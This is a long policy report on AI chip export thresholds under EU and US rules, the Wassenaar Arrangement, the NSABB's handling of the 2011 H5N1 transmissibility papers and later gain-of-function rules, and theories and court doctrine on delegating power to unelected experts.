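The EU's limits on AI chips use **total processing performance** (TPP). This multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The 2025 list required a licence for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The A100 fell below that, while its successor, the H100, scored nearly 16,000.

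A single limit of this kind invites manufacturers to sell chips just beneath it, and a customer can make up the difference by buying more of them. The 2026 regulation therefore adds a second band, which National Law Review (2026) describes. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 also needs a licence if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Density is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the silicon that does the computing, counting only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. For the A100, which measures 826 square millimetres:

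4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The A100 is now over the limit. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to fit American rules, has a TPP of about 2,370 on a chip of roughly the same size. Its density is about 2.9, so the rule does not cover it. The test is meant to catch chips that pack a lot of computing into little silicon, because a buyer can cheaply combine them into a large system.

A note restricts the new band to chips designed for data centres. Without it, the band would have covered some gaming cards, whose chips are small and fast. Whether a chip was designed for data centres can be disputed, since many people have run AI software on gaming cards and a manufacturer has a reason to describe a chip as made for games.

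American rules have used the same 1,600 and 5.92 since October 2023, with an upper limit of 4,800 instead of 6,000. An earlier American rule, from 2022, failed because it applied only to chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China. No Wassenaar meeting had adopted 1,600 or 5.92 when the EU wrote them into law.

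A limit on chips also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing time on restricted chips in Malaysia. On the day the EU published its list, the American government was due to publish the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This rule restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of resale. The EU's list has no equivalent.

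### Going around the veto or keeping the forum whole

The obvious argument for going around Russia is speed. Chip-making changes a lot in three years, and a technology that members have discussed but not listed can be sold in the meantime. A common European list also protects individual governments. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and had restricted exports to China under direct American pressure. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies* reports that the Commission wants to spare member states from facing such pressure alone.

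Industry groups largely accepted that the old arrangement wasn't working but differed over what to do. According to CSIS, VDMA, a German association of machinery makers, wanted members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did. Two Swedish associations wanted a separate European regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU worried that small companies would have to work out which of several national lists applied to them.

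Leaving Wassenaar would do more harm than its recent record suggests. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow its lists without belonging to it, and so do many countries with no specialists of their own. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, calls the lists "a public good". He runs the secretariat and has reason to praise them, but the 45 outside countries that attend its briefings outnumber the members. Members such as India and Turkey might not join a smaller group that seemed aimed at China. European governments are also wary of seeming to target China, because it can restrict exports of minerals that their factories need.

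The European method avoids much of this problem because it keeps the forum. SIPRI reports that Wassenaar members had already proposed and discussed the items that governments adopted on their own. The specialists in Vienna can therefore still argue over a definition with Japanese, American and Korean colleagues, and the states that agree can adopt it when Russia refuses. Russia also loses most of the benefit of its veto, because EU sanctions already ban exports to Russia of anything on the common list. Each new entry that Russia tried to block therefore applies to it automatically.

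The method also has limits. It appears to need the agreement of all 27 EU member states, any of which could hold out as Russia has at Wassenaar. It also works best where a few friendly countries make the product. The most advanced chip-making tools come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so it matters little that other Wassenaar members refuse to control them. Drones, ordinary lasers and much software come from dozens of countries, including China, which has never belonged to Wassenaar, so a European licence requirement would mostly send buyers elsewhere.

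## Dangerous biology research since 2004: the US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

Wassenaar's lists exempt information that is already public, which leaves open whether a scientist should publish a dangerous result. The US government took that question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board's hardest case came in 2011, when two laboratories wrote up experiments in which H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, became able to spread through the air between ferrets.

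### A board that could only advise

In October 2003, two years after letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans, a National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a report on **dual-use research**, meaning legitimate biology that somebody could use to cause harm. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. The Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research* reports that the committee also proposed that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) create an independent board to lead the effort.

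*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the National Research Council report by Fink's committee, relied heavily on scientists governing themselves and on the existing system for reviewing genetic engineering. The committee did not want science to be policed. The government took a similar approach with the board, which HHS (2004) announced on 4 March 2004. Miller's *New US board for biosecurity* described that approach as voluntary guidelines with no penalties for ignoring them. HHS (2005) named the first 24 members on 29 June 2005, and they met the next day.

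The board could not stop an experiment or forbid the publication of a paper, and no law required the government to respond to its advice. The health secretary appointed its members. Its staff came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds much of the research the board might question.

### The two manuscripts

Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*. NIH had funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread that way. Both papers described altered viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, so the results suggested that it could.

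The government asked the board to review the manuscripts that autumn. In December 2011 the board advised both teams to publish their conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. Vetted scientists and health officials would receive the full versions. According to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, NIH agreed and both journals held the papers back.

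Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his decision on withholding the details would depend heavily on a written government plan for getting them to the scientists who needed them. *Nature* took a similar position. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days, and later extended the pause for about a year.

In February WHO brought together a small group in Geneva, mostly flu specialists and officials. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and saw no quick way to set up selective sharing of the details. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data, answered questions and revised their manuscripts. HHS called the board back to review the new versions.

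The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarification.

### Why the board changed its mind

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to offer anyone an immediate route to misuse, and their findings might help health officials judge which viruses in birds and other animals were most worrying. Withholding the findings might also damage the cooperation on which flu preparedness depends. That cooperation had already faltered in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples, complaining that rich countries would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

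Changes to the manuscripts explain part of the reversal. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012) reports that Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, suspected members would have voted against the papers if they had come back unchanged. The revisions contained no new data but mainly clarified the existing data, especially the finding that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it. Fouchier said that the original paper had included this finding, though less clearly, and that some board members had misunderstood it. He did not feel free to correct the mistake publicly while the paper was under review, so for months newspapers described the virus as deadlier than it was. The board had also heard new epidemiological evidence about the benefits, which remained confidential.

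Six members voted against, although they had read the same clearer, revised paper and heard the same presentations as the majority. They concluded that Fouchier's manuscript would still directly enable misuse. They also thought the benefits would come slowly, because the world's surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. The two groups disagreed about a factual question, how dangerous the described virus was, and about how much a doubtful benefit should count. If three members of the majority had voted the other way, the vote would have been tied.

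Michael Osterholm, who runs the Minnesota infectious disease centre that publishes CIDRAP's news, was on the losing side. In a 12 April letter to NIH, leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his complaint that most of the speakers did this kind of flu research and had a stake in the decision. He had suggested disinterested scientists, but nobody invited them. Members heard that the data would help surveillance, but not from anyone who did surveillance in the field.

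The board says it consulted public health officials, flu experts, journal editors and security experts, among others. That doesn't contradict Osterholm, since a meeting can include many professions and still favor one side. His complaint is more credible because he supported research of this kind and objected only to how the board had reviewed it. But it is one dissenter's account of a closed meeting.

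Osterholm also called the classified security briefing incomplete and useless, and thought it had influenced many members. Its contents are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right. Either way, a classified briefing is a poor basis for public confidence, because the board could not explain what it had learned.

His most persuasive point was that members could in effect choose only between full publication and none, because officials had decided before the meeting that selective sharing was too difficult. The board's findings support this. Both the majority and the minority wrote that the government badly needed a way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate reason to see them, and the majority expected to see papers soon that ought not to circulate widely. The obstacles to selective sharing were partly legal. A 1985 presidential directive had made classification the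 government's only means of restricting federally funded basic research, and Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands. Without a scheme for sharing, the journals' condition could not be met either.

This explains why redaction was no longer an option, but not why most members then preferred publishing everything to publishing nothing. Keim said his own view of the risk had changed because of a policy the government released on 29 March, which required its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous agents, including H5N1. He had always worried about the next experiment, and now someone would review it beforehand.

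NIH had not answered Osterholm when Maher's report appeared on 16 April. Four days later NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board, because the information was valuable for pandemic preparedness. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

### The Dutch export permit

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Dutch officials were already considering in March whether export controls could block his paper. Following the Australia Group's list of pathogens, the European Union's dual-use list covers H5N1 and the technology for producing it. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, would count as exporting that technology.

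Fouchier first said he would send the paper without a licence, but then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court anyway, because it did not want to concede that a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied. It reasoned that Fouchier's project had a practical aim, and that he had combined his methods in a new way, even if each was already known. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission, fearing that European virologists would need a licence for every paper on a listed germ. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the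 licence.

The Dutch government could have kept the paper out of *Science* by refusing an export licence, whereas the US government had no power to block publication through its biosecurity board. American export rules generally exempt university research intended for publication, so Kawaoka did not need a licence. But export licensing was poorly suited to judging research. The Australia Group's specialists had listed H5N1 to keep weapons programmes from acquiring it, and a trade official applying that list had to decide whether the public benefit of a flu paper outweighed its danger. The licensing decision also comes after the experiment is over, when many people already know the result.

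### From a list of germs to a funding pause

The March 2012 policy moved the decision earlier, with officials reviewing projects before and during the work. They could ask for changes, classify the results or withdraw the money. The policy's definition of "dual use research of concern" closely followed one the board had proposed five years earlier. The board's definition therefore had more lasting influence than its judgment of the two papers.

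Work of this kind came to be called **gain-of-function research**, a broad term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a germ more dangerous to people.

In July 2014 the government dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members by email on a Sunday night. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that two of them had received no warning. Officials had just published an investigation into the mishandling of anthrax at a government laboratory. NIH lists no public meetings of the board between November 2012 and October 2014, so it had not met in public for more than a year and a half before the dismissals.

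That October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked the rebuilt board how to judge such work. In May 2016 the board proposed extra federal review, before funding, for research that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It accepted that some studies should never be done, but proposed deciding which ones case by case. The White House issued similar guidance in January 2017, and HHS lifted the pause that December once it had set up its own review panel.

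The new panel's members were anonymous. Its first approvals included projects from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier. The public learned of this in 2019 from a news report in *Science*. In 2023 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that HHS disclose who sat on the panel, or at least their expertise, and how they applied the criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

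By then the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 had made the subject bitterly partisan, and the board had reviewed the rules again. The 2017 rules covered only research on pathogens that were already likely to spread uncontrollably, and they exempted surveillance and vaccine work. In early 2023 the board recommended covering any pathogen that an experiment might make capable of causing a pandemic, ending the blanket exemptions, and merging the rules with the older system for dual-use research. The White House adopted much of this advice in a policy of May 2024, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

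### The ban of July 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to start. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to write a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH suspended the projects it had identified in June. The replacement was dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and was published on 28 July.

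*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines research as dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Federal agencies may not pay for such research anywhere. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for a group that campaigns against such experiments, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes appeared in the Fink Report. He believes the ban covers work like the 2011 bird flu studies.

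Fink's committee proposed its categories as reasons to review an experiment carefully, but the government has now used much the same categories to define what it will not fund. The government also dropped the list of named germs, so the rule can apply to any biological agent.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes without aiming at it. Suppose a laboratory wants to study how a bacterium responds to a new antibiotic, and specialists see a small but real chance that the work would produce a dangerous resistant strain. The steps would be:

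1. The lead scientist declares the risk in writing, and a committee of at least five people at the university helps to weigh risks against benefits.
2. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a plan that changes the experiment so that the dangerous outcome does not occur.
3. A new federal panel, the independent third-party review body, studies the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
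4. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

If specialists thought the resistant strain technically possible but highly unlikely, the project would fall outside the category. Much depends on the scientist's own first judgement, and the policy sets penalties for false declarations. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that an institution could lose its funding for up to five years and face a fraud claim. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists reported no risk.

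The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the categories were too broad and would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend money on safer laboratories and training instead. The auditors' review of the evidence partly supports both sides. They found broad agreement that such research can endanger the public, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. They also found that it had taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect people. That knowledge will matter more to people who value early warning of a pandemic than to those who want only a vaccine.

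The ban applies only to federal funding for the experiments, so a company that pays for its own can continue. The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress.

### Who decides now

The new panel takes over the main task the NSABB had worked on for a decade, advising officials on how to treat risky experiments, and applies that advice to individual projects. Like the NSABB, it can only make recommendations. The funding agency makes the decision, and the president's office has the final word on how every agency carries out the policy. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), agencies must also report each year to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office.

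The panel is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and officials may sit on it. It should at least be more open than the anonymous panel of 2017, because it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report its recommendations every year.

Agencies had 90 days, until October 2026, to create the panel and 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance. Neither the panel's charter nor its membership appears to be public yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the panel and the guidance exist, so a missed deadline prolongs the pause without anyone having to judge the experiments.

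In December 2022 Congress wrote the NSABB into statute, and the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* still requires the health secretary to maintain it. But the statute sets no minimum number of expert members and does not require anyone to consult the board or respond to it. The July 2026 policy assigns the board no role.

The board is close to dormant. In September 2026, NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024. It still showed a charter from April 2024, which was due to lapse after two years unless renewed. The charter put the board's running costs at about $147,000 a year, excluding staff, and assigned it a fifth of one employee's time. When the board began, CIDRAP's *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research* reported an estimate of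 $976,000, though that figure may have covered more. The board declined without being abolished or having its members dismissed. By contrast, the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

The board's last assignment is also unfinished. In 2024 the government asked it how to limit the risks of computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens, including how to test AI models for that ability and how to control access to them. NIH lists no report. The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. Under the policy, the White House science office will convene a group of federal officials to monitor the subject.

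Some members of Congress want experts to be able to block funding for high-risk biology research, a power the NSABB never had. Bills introduced in both chambers in March 2025 would create an independent board that would have to approve such research before an agency could fund it. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

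## Principles for handing power to unelected experts, 1990 to today

Since the 1990s, political scientists, economists and philosophers have debated when a democracy should give experts binding power, as the bills on biology research would, and what it should ask for in return. Most were thinking of central banks and regulatory agencies, whose decisions bind people directly, so their arguments apply less closely to a purely advisory body such as ICRP.

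### Promises that politicians struggle to keep

The usual explanation for delegation is that experts know more. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, thought that this could not be the whole story. Elected politicians write very detailed tax laws, and a government short of knowledge can hire consultants. He thought the main reason today was that elected governments find it hard to make believable promises. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

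1. Politicians face regular elections, so they have little reason to pursue policies that pay off after the next one.
2. A legislature cannot bind its successor, which may reverse any policy.
3. Some policies work only if people expect them to last.
4. An agency at one remove from elections can hold a steadier course.
5. A government can therefore make such a policy believable by giving it to an independent agency.

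Water supply shows why the third premise matters. Suppose a company needs to charge 9 cents a unit to recover the cost of a new waterworks, but only 5 cents to cover its running costs. Once the works exist, a mayor seeking votes can cap the price at 6 cents. The company will keep pumping, because that still covers its running costs, but it will never recover its investment. If it foresees this, it won't build. Majone cites some economic historians who think this is why nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking over from cities.

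In his 1997 essay *Is Government Too Political?*, Alan Blinder suggested that Congress might do better to delegate more health, tax and environmental policy to unelected experts. He had served on the president's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He had often defended the Federal Reserve's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work, and brings the pain of fighting inflation before the benefit. He came to think that health, tax and environmental policy had much the same features.

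Blinder's example was an independent tax authority. Congress would decide what to tax and how far to redistribute income, and appointed professionals would work out the details. Congress could then accept or reject the whole package in a single vote, as it had done with a commission's list of military bases to close. He wanted five safeguards, which he took from the Federal Reserve:

- The legislature grants the power and can take it back.
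- Elected politicians choose the basic goals.
- They also appoint the people at the top.
- The agency explains its decisions to the public.
- Politicians can reverse a decision in extreme circumstances.

ICRP lacks most of these safeguards. No legislature gave it a goal, and its members choose their own successors. But any government can decline its limits, which is a stronger check than the fifth safeguard.

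Blinder admitted that he had no good answer for decisions that help some groups at the expense of others. There is a case for giving these decisions to experts because lobbying does the most harm there, but choosing who should lose is a matter of values, which is a reason to keep experts out. He also conceded that the evidence on important questions is rarely conclusive and that experts have political views of their own. Nearly thirty years later, in *Worlds Apart*, Blinder (2026) hoped to narrow the gap between sound economics and good politics but did not expect anyone to close it.

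Evidence for Majone's theory is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the European Commission. To his surprise, legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation meant to win credibility than with delegation meant to save effort. A government that wanted to bind itself would presumably give its delegate more freedom. Majone could answer that he never asked for unchecked agencies. He held that politicians can transfer their powers but not their legitimacy, and that this loss may be the largest drawback of delegating. To make up for it, he wanted agencies to give reasons for their decisions and politicians to have a clear procedure for overruling them that was neither too easy nor too hard to use.

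Majone's model was German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who may allow it for the good of the whole economy. The minister must first get an opinion from a separate commission, and everyone can see who made the decision, so ministers seldom overrule the office. By contrast, changing the European Central Bank's status generally requires every member state to agree to amend a treaty. Majone thought this made the bank too little accountable.

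### Experts who agree with one another

Majone and Blinder explain why a government might choose to bind itself, but not why governments follow a body like ICRP, which has no power over them. Peter Haas offered an explanation in his *Introduction* to a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He described **epistemic communities**, networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

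Haas argues that when ministers face an uncertain problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, they may not know what their own country's interest is. They ask specialists, who give them an interpretation as well as facts. If specialists in several countries share an interpretation, their governments come to define their interests similarly, and agreement becomes easier. The specialists' influence lasts longest where they gain posts in ministries and international secretariats.

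That describes radiation protection well. But Haas was explaining how experts gain influence, and his account gives no reason to think they should have it. He defined expert networks partly by their shared values, so a government that takes a network's advice also takes on some of its values. He also accepted that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve. American regulators, for instance, used ICRP's model of risk for decades while refusing to adopt its limit for workers.

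The theory has been tested less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Researchers who pick cases where experts succeeded cannot tell how often equally united experts failed.

### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought experts had gained too much power. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argued that voters can remove a bad government without losing faith in the system, but they cannot remove a central banker, so each failure may slowly reduce trust in government. He agreed with Majone that expertise alone does not justify handing over a decision, because an independent body could give its advice in public and let a politician decide. He also thought a commitment problem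 was not enough, because most of government has one, and Majone's argument taken alone would justify delegating almost everything.

Tucker therefore added conditions drawn from democratic values. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, lists five. Delegation is desirable when:

- the goal is clear and others can monitor progress towards it;
- support for the goal is strong across parties and over time;
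- there is, or could be, a commitment problem;
- people accept the agency's tools and expect them to work;
- pursuing the goal does not generally mean making big choices about who gains and who loses, or shifting political power.

Tucker also proposes rules for how to delegate a decision that passes these tests. The legislature should set the objective after public debate. The agency should make decisions by vote, with one vote per member, and publish the principles it will follow. It should interfere with people's freedoms no more than its purpose requires, and give elected representatives enough information to judge whether to keep the arrangement. An agency with more than one mission should have a separate committee for each.

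Tucker expected a specific objective to limit how far politicians could change policy by replacing the people in charge. He listed the Environmental Protection Agency's instructions on air quality among his examples of vague objectives. American air pollution law does not specify how much harm is acceptable, so replacing the members of the clean air committee could change the limit it recommended.

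A more precise law would give appointees less discretion, but Congress has good reason not to write one, because it would have to say how many early deaths it was willing to accept. Majone discusses one explanation of delegation, that legislators grant power in vague terms to disguise their responsibility for the results. Politicians who delegate for this reason will not want to set the clear objective that Tucker requires.

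### Bodies with no legislature above them

Tucker's scheme also needs a legislature that can set the goal and later change it. Codex and the Wassenaar Arrangement have no such legislature. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a standard of legitimacy for international bodies. They defined legitimacy as the right to rule, not a widespread belief that an institution has that right.

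They first rejected the idea that a body is legitimate because states agreed to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They thought a body normally needs the continuing consent of democracies to be legitimate, but that this consent is not enough. A poor democracy has little real choice but to join the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not fully voluntary, and voters have little influence over officials so many steps removed from them. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners whom the rules affect. A worldwide democracy would solve that problem, but the conditions for one do not exist.

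Buchanan and Keohane proposed that an international body should not persist in violating basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should follow its own procedures and pursue its declared goals. The more fully it does these things, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders often lack the facts to judge this, so Buchanan and Keohane used openness as a substitute test. A body that persistently withholds the information needed to assess it is presumably illegitimate. They also pointed out that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors, so outsiders must be able to challenge whom a body answers to.

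The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement do badly on openness because both deliberate in private. They could still be legitimate under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because preventing a great harm may make up for other failings. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the harm would otherwise have happened. China's reactor sales to Pakistan raise a separate doubt about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because a group that cannot hold a member to its guidelines is not fully following its own procedures.

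### Who says what counts as science?

Blinder's division of labour requires somebody to separate technical questions from questions of value. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that anyone could do so in advance. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied scientists who advised the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, including members of the clean air committee. She found that advisers and officials negotiated the border between science and policy as they went along. Once they agreed to call a judgement scientific, outsiders found it much harder to challenge.

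If Jasanoff is right, a legislature that delegates "only the technical part" of a decision cannot know how much power it has handed over. For example, governments receive JECFA's safety factor of 100 as part of a scientific finding.

Defenders of delegation can accept Jasanoff's finding. She did not want agencies to do without advisers, and she thought advice often worked better when there was room to negotiate. *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, in The Regulatory Review, concedes that politics and administration cannot be neatly separated. It concludes that only politics can settle the boundary between them, so delegation needs careful public debate. Advisers can also write down where they think their science stops, as the ozone committee did in 2014.

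### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund raised a different objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He granted that some people know better than others what a government should do, but argued that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, and any group chosen for its education may share undetected biases. Knowing better therefore gives no right to rule. For example, understanding what 20 millisieverts a year does to a reactor worker does not entitle a physicist to decide what risks the worker must take.

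Estlund's objection can be answered for ICRP by pointing out that elected governments adopt its limits, as long as those governments could realistically refuse. The United States could, since it has its own specialists and wrote its own justification for a higher limit. A small country that copies an export control list because it has nobody able to write one can refuse only formally. The objection is stronger there, even though the country's parliament passed the law.

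The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens should not be asked to defer blindly to experts, that is, with no way to check or contest their decisions. In her view, citizens in a democracy should be able to see the laws they obey as laws they could endorse. Experts may reach a better policy sooner, but the public still has to live by it, and the policy will not hold unless the public has been persuaded.

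The dispute over hormone-treated beef supports her argument. After the WTO ruled against Europe's ban on the meat, European consumers still did not want it, and the ban remained in place.

People constantly defer to experts, but Lafont objects only to deference without control. A duty to give reasons and a working way to overturn decisions largely answer her objection. Few citizens will read a toxicology report, so in practice they depend on others to do it, as when environmental groups used official data to challenge the American exemption for methyl bromide. Such groups would have little evidence to use if an expert body published nothing.

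### Three bodies against the tests

Tucker wrote his tests for agencies that can issue binding decisions, and he meant them to show when delegation is legitimate, not to predict whether it will succeed. Still, a body that fails them would probably face more disputes about its right to decide, and the history of ICRP, Codex and the Wassenaar Arrangement allows a rough check of that prediction.

| Test | ICRP | Codex | Wassenaar |
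|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal that others can monitor | Partly: doses are measurable, cancers from low doses are not | Partly: it pursues both safe food and fair trade | No: nobody can measure "stability" |
| Settled preferences | Mostly | Yes for most foods, no for growth drugs | No: members disagree about who is a threat |
| Commitment problem | Yes: cancers appear decades later | Yes: importers can pass off protectionism as safety | Yes: each exporter gains by selling what others refuse to sell |
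| Tools that work | Yes | Yes | Mainly where few countries make the product |
| No big choices about winners and losers | No: workers bear the risk and employers the cost | No for growth drugs | No: a new entry costs some exporters far more than others |

Tucker's tests fit Codex best. The drawn-out fights there were over growth drugs, on which public preferences were least settled and exporters had the most to gain. This suggests applying the tests to each kind of substance separately, because a single answer for all of Codex would hide the difference. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reports that Tucker preferred a single goal, or several in a clear order of importance. Codex has no such order to apply when safety and trade conflict.

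Wassenaar does worst on the tests, and its members have failed to agree on the most important new technologies since 2022. The nuclear suppliers broadly share a goal, and they have kept changing their lists even with Russia as a member. That supports the test of settled preferences. But Wassenaar had no clearer goal in 2005, when members rewrote the computer limit, or in 2017, when they repaired the entry on intrusion software. The tests therefore identify a weakness but don't show when it will stop members from updating the lists.

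The decision rule explains more. Codex members were almost evenly split over ractopamine but still adopted limits, by a margin of two votes, because their rules allowed a majority to decide. Under Tucker's rule of one person, one vote, the same disagreement would have shown at Wassenaar, but no single member could have blocked the result.

The tests are least useful for explaining ICRP's record. ICRP fails several of them, yet governments have adopted its system more widely than almost any other. Part of the explanation is that ICRP only advises. Tucker offered public advice as the alternative to delegation, and advice does not have to pass his tests as long as the government then makes a real decision. But a government that copies the limit every time has in practice delegated the decision, and Haas's account of specialists who share one model explains why so many governments do this.

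The tests are better at identifying what ICRP's critics would object to. Karl Morgan's charge that members protected their employers is about who gains and who loses. So is the American dispute over ALARA in 2026, which concerns how much an employer should have to spend to reduce a worker's radiation dose.

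## What courts allow, 1935 to 2026: legal limits on outside rule-makers

Courts ask whether the legislature could lawfully hand over the decision and whether a public official could still refuse the outside body's limit. Their question is narrower than that of philosophers such as Estlund, who ask whether experts ought to hold power. A ministry that copies an expert body's limit every time can pass the legal test, because it could have refused. American and European judges have reached broadly similar rules, but they differ over treaty bodies, and American judges disagree among themselves about private enforcers.

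### Congress must give an instruction

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the **nondelegation doctrine**, Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court restated this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, so that judges and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law.

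In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down part of a Depression-era recovery law that let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition". The codes became binding when the president approved them, and the law gave him almost no guidance about which to approve. The case began when prosecutors charged four brothers who sold chickens in Brooklyn with breaking the poultry code. Since 1935, the Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too little guidance.

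*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) shows how easy the test has become to pass. Businesses argued that Congress had given EPA no principle for setting air quality limits. A lower court agreed, because ozone and fine particles have no known safe level and EPA's reading of the law gave it no basis for deciding where to stop. All nine justices disagreed, reading "requisite to protect the public health" as meaning sufficient but no stricter than necessary, and holding that Congress need not state how much harm is too much. The instruction is lawful, though Tucker thought it too vague for a democracy.

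Congress must give more guidance when it gives more power. It can say little when it lets an agency define a "country elevator", a type of grain store, but must say more about rules that affect the whole economy. A law letting an agency halt the release of general-purpose AI models would need fairly detailed instructions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in the 2025 case that courts presume Congress has not delegated the power to make rules of great political and economic significance unless it clearly says so. An agency would therefore struggle to justify limits on frontier AI under an old statute about something else.

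### Private parties may advise

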